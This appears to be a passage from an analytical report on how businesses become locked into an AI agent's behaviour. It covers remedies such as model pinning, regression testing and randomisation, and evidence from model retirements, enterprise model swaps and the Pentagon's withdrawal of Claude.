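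The objection sets a high standard of proof, and Sydow and colleagues accept much of it. They require evidence that a better alternative exists, that the organisation cannot pursue it, and that a self-reinforcing mechanism is the reason. Heavy use of an agent does not meet that standard. For instance, developers at the software company that doubled its output switched coding tools, and output kept rising.

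In the wholesaler's example, a third-degree case could arise from annual budgeting. After 12 months there are 60 dependents, and reworking them would cost $120,000. A manager with an annual budget would compare this with the new rule's one-year gain of $72,000 and keep the waiver. If the new rule would last three years, it would gain $216,000, so the company would be giving up $96,000 by keeping the waiver.

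### If agents make rework cheap

A newer objection is that agents can do the rework themselves. Coding agents can search a company's software for places that assume the old behaviour, rewrite them and run the tests. Some of these changes are also small. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that replacing a model typically meant changing six lines in applications that only send prompts, but 693 in fine-tuned ones.

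If rework cost $200 per dependent instead of $2,000, ending the waiver would pay for itself within 12 months with up to 360 dependents. At five new dependents a month, the wholesaler would have six years to act. This objection is strong where the dependents are programs whose code an agent can read.

But agents also make it cheaper to create dependents. If N grows by r dependents a month, the change stops paying after

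t = (G × H) / (c × r)

months. Dividing c by ten and multiplying r by ten leaves t unchanged, so with 50 new dependents a month the wholesaler would be back to the eighth month. Carlsson told IT Brew that agents are cheap and easy to start, partly because vendors subsidise their use, and that companies then have to maintain them and find them harder to replace. Nobody has established whether the cost of rework is falling faster than the number of dependents is rising.

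Some rework also has little to do with code. An agent can rewrite the accounting program in minutes, but customers who have thrown away their receipts cannot get them back, and sales representatives still have to explain why a promise no longer holds.

### Fixing the model version

A business can try to avoid the problem by staying on one version of a model, which engineers call pinning. Sculley and colleagues describe the same approach for data that one system takes from another, where a team uses a frozen copy until it has checked the new one. They note that the frozen copy can go out of date and that maintaining several versions costs money.

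Pinning also has a time limit when a provider owns the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that businesses have had to replace proprietary models roughly every 12 months, before the hosting platform removes the old one. In that time the refund agent would have gained 60 dependents, well over the 36 at which the change stops being worthwhile over a year. Pinning may also make dependents accumulate faster, since people are more willing to build on something that stays the same. A business that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it for longer, but the model will continue to gain dependents.

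Pinning the model does not guarantee that the agent will stay the same either. The agent's memory can keep growing, and it can pick up a deleted rule again from old records.

If the wholesaler already has to check every dependent because its model is being retired, ending the waiver at the same time adds less work than ending it separately. The wholesaler still needs to test the two changes separately to know which one caused a problem.

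### Regression tests

A business can also keep a set of past cases with their expected results and run every new version on them, as 6sense does when it changes models.

Tests need many cases to detect a moderate decline. Suppose the old version handles 95% of claims correctly and the wholesaler wants to know if a new one handles only 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If it tests each version on a separate sample, the standard formula for the number of cases per version is

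n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10] / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. If a clerk needs five minutes to judge each result, 430 cases take about 36 hours. Those cases cover only one kind of claim, and ten kinds would need about 4,300 cases per version. Detecting a drop from 95% to 94% would take about 8,200 cases per version for a single kind of claim.

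Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If only the old version is right on 7% of the cases and only the new version is right on 2%, about 280 cases are enough. Using past claims whose correct decision is already known also saves checking time, at least where an exact answer, such as the refund amount, is enough to judge the result.

A new model can fail a test without being worse than the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* points out that a prompt written for the old model may not suit the new one, so a fair test requires adapting the prompt first. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving a commercial application called Tursio to newer models. It reports that the move still took significant effort after the team had assembled a representative set of tests, and that Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

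A more basic problem is that the quickest way to write a test is to record what the agent does now as the expected result, which preserves its faults. If the agent leaves out the 8% sales tax when refunding a $100 purchase, the recorded answer is $100. A corrected version would pay $108 and fail the test, and an engineer in a hurry might undo the correction.

The wholesaler could reduce this risk by labelling each expected result to show whether the policy requires it, a known dependent relies on it, or the agent merely happened to do it. A failure in the last group may need no action. But somebody has to assign the labels, and undeclared dependents will rely on some of the results that look accidental.

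### Running the old and new versions side by side

The wholesaler could let the old agent keep deciding claims while the new one processes the same claims without paying anyone. Comparing their decisions would show where they differ before any customer is affected. It would not show how customers and other teams react, since the new agent's decisions would not take effect. It would also miss most undeclared dependents, because their procedures would still receive the old agent's output.

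Giving the new agent a small share of real claims can expose some of these dependencies. If it handles 5% of claims and writes the refund amount on a different line, the accounting program will fail on a few refunds instead of all of them. Plans that depend on a rate are harder to find this way. If the new agent handled 50 of the 1,000 small claims made without a receipt each month and paid only half of them, the total number paid would fall from about 900 to 880, barely outside the range finance expects.

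Both arrangements mean paying for and maintaining two agents. They also need an end date, because if the old agent remains available indefinitely, teams have no reason to do their rework and new dependents may build on it.

### Writing the behaviour down

Managers could instead list what the agent actually does, decide which parts they endorse and write those into a specification. Sydow and colleagues consider similar reflection the first step in breaking a path, because people have to notice a pattern they take for granted, and understand what sustains it, before they can interrupt it. For the refund agent, the specification might keep same-day settlement, require receipts from the next quarter and state that the order of claims within a batch may change at any time.

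A precise specification can also make it easier to change models. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri told IT Brew that different models are more likely to behave alike if prompts are precise. He also recommended splitting complicated agents into simpler functions.

The wholesaler would also need to know who relies on each behaviour. Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions or strict service agreements, which would make teams identify themselves before their programs could read the agent's output. This would identify the team behind the accounting program, but not a sales representative who has simply noticed that small claims go through.

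Some behaviour is hard to write down at all. Sculley and colleagues observe that people turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot express what they want as ordinary program logic. Promising a behaviour in writing also encourages more people to rely on it, so the managers should promise only what they are prepared to maintain.

### Deliberately varying what is not guaranteed

The last remedy is to vary a behaviour so that people don't come to rely on it, as Go's designers did with the iteration order of maps. The wholesaler could have its agent hold a random tenth of claims until the next day. The accountant whose spreadsheet assumes same-day settlement would then discover the problem in her first month, when it would be easy to fix.

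Random variation suits details such as timing, order and layout, where customers lose little from it. Randomly refusing refunds would be unfair to customers, and the finance team could still plan around the average.

Sculley and colleagues recommend randomisation for a related purpose. A model that influences which data it later learns from can reinforce its own behaviour, so they suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. The wholesaler could send a random 5% of claims to its clerks without showing them the agent's decision. The agent's memory would then keep receiving independent examples, and the clerks would stay in practice. Sculley and colleagues did not test whether randomisation discourages people from relying on a system.

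Variation has to start early. If the agent settled every claim on the same day for a year and then began delaying some, the delays would disrupt the accountant's work just as any other change would.

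## What happened when models were retired, swapped or withdrawn

Providers regularly retire old models, businesses swap models by choice, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using one. If an agent's behaviour becomes harder to reverse as others build on it, such changes should take more work than entering a different model name. They often do, but the extra work doesn't always arise because people relied on how the old model behaved.

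A change of model can be difficult for several reasons, and accounts of difficult changes tend to mix them together.

| Cause of difficulty | In the refund case | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on particular behaviour | The accounting program reads the refund amount from the first line of each message | Whenever the new model's habits differ, even if it is better overall |
| Technical and certification work | An engineer has to edit the software, and the company's bank has to approve it | Even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one |
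| Preference for a better product | The clerks find that the old model writes clearer letters | Only if people consider the new model worse, whether or not they have built anything on the old one |

Reliance and technical work can both produce lock-in, but a preference for the old model cannot.

### Retired models in open-source software

When a provider retires a model, it sets a shutdown date, after which requests to that model fail. Retirements therefore show what developers do when they cannot keep using the old version.

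In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University searched the code-hosting platform GitHub for changes in which developers moved away from a retired model. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 candidate changes in 17,703 public projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to a particular retirement, using dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that the providers had already shut down.

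The matching relied on the short descriptions that developers attach to their changes, so it made mistakes. Two researchers from Kim's group independently read a sample of 300 matches, and both judged only 62% to be genuine moves away from a retired model. Most of the others updated a list of models, moved to that model or only mentioned its name. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them. After Kim adjusted for this, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% interval from 79% to 84%), compared with 72% before the adjustment. The median change came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

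The two readers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as production repairs, meaning fixes to something in use that had broken, although the paper's abstract describes these migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some of the planned changes may have concerned applications nobody was using at the time. Roughly a third of all genuine migrations were therefore late repairs (0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33), but this is only approximate because the readers' sample did not reflect each provider's share of the migrations.

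In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the application had hidden the error, for example by returning an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, so a user who had learned to trust it would have seen no error message to suggest that anything had changed.

#### Length of notice

Developers who had less notice were more often late to migrate. After adjustment, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, while most of the OpenAI retirements in the study came with about six months or more. The unadjusted figures varied widely between individual retirements.

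| Retired model or service | Notice (days) | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim estimated the relationship across individual changes. The odds of a late migration are the number of late migrations divided by the number of timely ones, and in the adjusted estimate they fall with notice as

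odds ∝ (days of notice)^(−1.36).

Suppose 90% of developers are late when they have 60 days' notice, so the odds of being late are 9 to 1. Tripling the notice to 180 days multiplies those odds by 3^(−1.36) ≈ 0.22, which brings them to about 2 to 1, so 67% would be late. With a year's notice, about 44% would be late.

This evidence is weaker than the number of code changes suggests, because notice length varies only between retirements, and there were just 13 of them. Longer notice was moderately correlated with fewer late migrations (−0.53), but the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for a full year's notice comes from a single case, the Assistants API. It was a service, not a model, and developers who used it had to rewrite code instead of changing a model name, which may have led them to plan ahead.

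Developers may not rush to switch models when a shutdown date is postponed. Google first set a firm shutdown date of 31 March 2026 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, then postponed it to 1 June. From February to July, developers made 23 to 29 changes a week to move off the model, with no rush around either date. By contrast, in the week after each of three Claude shutdowns with about 60 days' notice, there were 25 times as many fixes as in a typical earlier week.

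#### Effort and type of application

The size of a typical change depended heavily on what the developers had built. The table gives medians for files and lines.

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent or tool use | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
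| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Agents needed about ten times as many new lines as applications that only send prompts. Fine-tuned applications needed the most because their developers could not transfer the old model's extra training to its replacement. The gap was just as clear among the changes that the two readers had confirmed, where prompt-only applications needed 7 lines and the others needed 224 to 411. Line counts are a crude measure of effort because a developer may include unrelated edits in the same change.

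Most of this work was technical. In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. Sometimes the replacement also rejected settings that the old model had accepted, so changing the name was not enough to get the application working again. Pinning a dated version of a model was the direct cause of the problem in only 6 of the 118 migrations on which both readers agreed.

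The figures are much weaker evidence of how far developers relied on the old model's behaviour. Only 8% of the changes modified a prompt, and only 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests. Developers who changed only the model name may have had nothing that depended on the old model's habits, or they may not have checked, so a small edit does not prove that an application worked as well afterwards.

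#### Changing provider and learning from experience

Among 2,236 migrations whose descriptions named the new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave their provider than other developers.

The study did not ask developers what they would have preferred, so staying with the same provider may not mean they were locked in. Staying may have been easiest, since providers usually recommend a successor that accepts similar requests. Some developers may also have liked their provider's models best.

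Kim found little sign that developers learned to act earlier. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and on subsequent occasions. With so few projects, the true change in the late share could be anywhere from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 13. Subsequent migrations did come sooner after shutdown, with a median of 22 days instead of 45, so experience may have helped developers react faster.

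About 70% of migrations were still late in the few projects that already used an abstraction layer, which lets an application send requests to different models without changes throughout the code. These projects added a median of 20 lines when migrating, compared with 8 for projects without a layer, although the paper concludes that a layer reduces the code changes needed. The two groups probably contained different kinds of application, so the comparison does not settle whether it does.

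#### What the study can say about businesses

Many public repositories contain personal projects, demonstrations or abandoned experiments, with no paying customers and nobody on duty when a model disappears. A company that earns money from an application has stronger reasons to prepare, although it may also have built more on the old model. Popularity made little difference in Kim's data. In projects that no GitHub user had starred, 72% of migrations were late, compared with 74% in projects with at least 100 stars. But stars measure interest among programmers, not whether a business depends on the software.

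The search also found only projects whose developers had switched models and named the old one when they did. Projects abandoned after a shutdown are largely missing, so the study cannot show what share of applications survive a retirement. It does show that thousands of developers managed to move, usually with a small edit. They had to move whether or not it was worth it to them, because a retirement ends everyone's use of a model. Anyone who could get the old model only from its provider also lost its behaviour permanently.

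### Swaps that businesses chose to make

A business that swaps models voluntarily can usually go back, at least until the provider retires the old one. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system during the past 12 months while keeping the application around it.

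Among those whose companies had swapped a model:

- 70% reported at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who reported more than a month.
- 13% said the swap took almost no effort.
- 55% said the new model performed as well as the old one or better.
- 45% said either that performance had dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that it had gone back to the original model.

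Weeks of work did not always mean that the new model was worse. Since 70% reported such work and 55% were satisfied with performance, at least 25% must have reported both. Their engineers may have spent the time testing, or adapting the application until the new model did well.

The article does not give the number of respondents, but other rounds of VentureBeat's monthly survey were small. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June round on this subject had 101 respondents. In August, 162 companies named a main platform for their agents, according to Marshall (2026) in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. If October's total was also 162, about 76 respondents had been through a swap, and the margin of sampling error on the 70% would be roughly 10 percentage points either way. With a total of 101, it would be about 13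 points. VentureBeat also notes that its samples are self-selected, so people who had a difficult swap could have been more likely to answer, and these margins don't account for that bias.

#### Why the swaps took work

VentureBeat did not ask why companies had swapped models or which parts they had to rework, so the survey cannot separate the three causes of difficulty. Interviews in the same article illustrate two of them.

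Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, said that engineers tailor an application to the behaviour of the model they start with, and a new model may act differently. In his experience, newer models often do not give better results in an existing application. He said the harness affects results more than the choice among leading models, so Box tests harnesses and models in combination.

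Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, said the company had fine-tuned a smaller model for an agent that helps people shop, and would have to repeat such training for every new model. PayPal has since decided to fine-tune less. It did the fine-tuning during research and testing, before the agent reached customers, so the example mainly illustrates the technical work of changing models and does not show what happens when users already rely on an agent.

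Sudhanshu Bist, who is responsible for platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said he would replace a larger model with a small one in an open-source coding challenge, but would probably keep the existing model in a production system. The survey's swaps don't include people who keep their existing model. The 53% of respondents who did not report a swap may include satisfied companies and others that expected swapping to be too much trouble, so the survey could understate how hard a typical swap would be.

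#### Evidence of faster movement

Other data suggest that companies change models readily. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports figures from Vercel, which runs a gateway between applications and AI models. Models on the gateway have a half-life of about six weeks, and most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

These figures are compatible with VentureBeat's. Vercel measured traffic, which can move to new models when developers start new applications or when a few heavy users switch, even if most older applications keep their existing models. Vercel's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easier. And companies may consider an upgrade worth several weeks of work, so swaps can be frequent even when each one takes that long.

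Two surveys by vendors are broadly consistent with VentureBeat's. Zapier reports that 66% of respondents had tried to move between AI platforms. Of those, 42% said the move went smoothly, while 58% said it failed or took much more effort than expected. In the same survey, according to Pipeline, 41% of respondents thought a switch would take two to five business days, and 13% thought they could do it in one. Zapier sells software that connects applications and recommends it as a way to swap models without rebuilding the system around them. It therefore benefits if readers believe switching is hard without such a product. Changing a whole platform is also a bigger job than replacing one model.

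Sinch, which sells customer-communication services, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of the companies had shut down or rolled back an agent that dealt with customers, most commonly because customer data had been exposed. Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figure does not show how long the agents had been running or what the withdrawals disrupted. If the figure is even roughly right, though, many companies have withdrawn an agent after deploying it.

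VentureBeat's survey also suggests that companies can reverse a swap, because some had gone back to their original model. How many did so is unclear, because the 45% also includes companies that reworked their application. The survey does not show that these companies could have reversed a behaviour that had been in place for years.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The largest documented withdrawal began with a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted its agreement with the US Department of Defense to ban the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which meant the department and its contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's products.

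Sources date this decision differently. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced it on 27 February. A Reuters report in Military Times gives 3 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the formal designation to 5 March. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon said on the same day that it had notified the company.

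An internal memo of 6 March then gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. According to CBS News, contractors had the same period to stop using the products in their work for the department. The department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, but only for critical national security work with no workable alternative, and only to units that submitted a plan for managing the risk.

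#### What people had built on the model

Claude had been the first AI model to run on the military's classified networks, where staff used it mainly to search and summarise large amounts of intelligence. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said it worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons. But some staff had used it to build their own agents and automated workflows. The case is therefore relevant to agents, though much of it concerns a tool that people consulted.

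Some of the difficulty came from reliance on Claude's particular behaviour. Maven, Palantir's military intelligence platform, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers also complained that they would lose the agents they had built to sift through data.

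Users who had spent months with Claude had also learned which prompts worked badly and which answers needed a second look, according to Scientific American. After a switch, they might check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, as in the incompatible update that Bansal and colleagues tested. Users with the most customised workflows had the most to relearn. In March, Kahn forecast a somewhat higher risk that people would rely too much on the new system in its early stages, but nobody has published measurements of whether such errors increased.

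#### Approvals and technical work

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple. But the department had to disconnect each use of Claude separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor said only that it could take months.

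Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in operations in Iran. The department would have needed approvals even if the new model had behaved exactly like Claude.

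Some smaller organisations stopped using Claude much faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor who said, within days of the ban, that ten start-ups in his firm's portfolio had backed away from Claude for defence work. The start-ups were still looking for replacements, so this shows only that they could stop using Claude quickly.

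#### Resistance and preference

Some users tried to delay replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. A chief information officer at another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

That bet is a reason for delay separate from the three causes of difficulty, because even a user who could switch easily has good reason to wait if a ban may soon end. Contractors were also considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. The uncertainty lasted well beyond the deadline. A court in California struck down one of two legal designations in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other at the end of September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk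 Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Other complaints were about quality. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, disagreed in September, saying that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, while the people who praised Claude had used it or worked on systems that contained it. Neither side offered a systematic comparison.

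One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the department's general AI platform did not let users build agents or connect it to their email, so a different model with the same restrictions might have been just as slow.

Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. An official called this wasteful, but it shows that those employees could still do the work without AI. Their difficulty was losing a faster tool, which may have had nothing to do with Claude's particular habits.

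#### Whether the withdrawal succeeded

On 10 September, shortly after the deadline, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the previous week for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, according to the BBC's report (republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

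These accounts are partly consistent, since Michael had said that a tenth of the work remained. They disagree more about Maven. Michael said the department had moved all of Maven's work months earlier, but Kahn told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that removing it quickly would have been difficult. There is no public record of which systems changed and when, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from Maven.

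It is also uncertain whether all use has ended. Asked about current use in a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work, according to coverage reposted by Freedom Bunker (*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That is narrower than the October statement and does not rule out other uses.

If the October statement is correct, the Pentagon took about seven months to remove a model that many people had built their work on. It missed its own deadline by about a month but finished much sooner than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated for certification. The department may have hurried its approvals, or put new models into systems it had already certified.

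Reversal was therefore possible, at least for an organisation that could order its staff to comply and had contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI for replacements. Few businesses have that much authority over everyone who relies on their agents, especially their customers. The Pentagon has not published how much the change cost or whether its staff's work became slower or less accurate, so the case does not show whether the withdrawal was worth doing.
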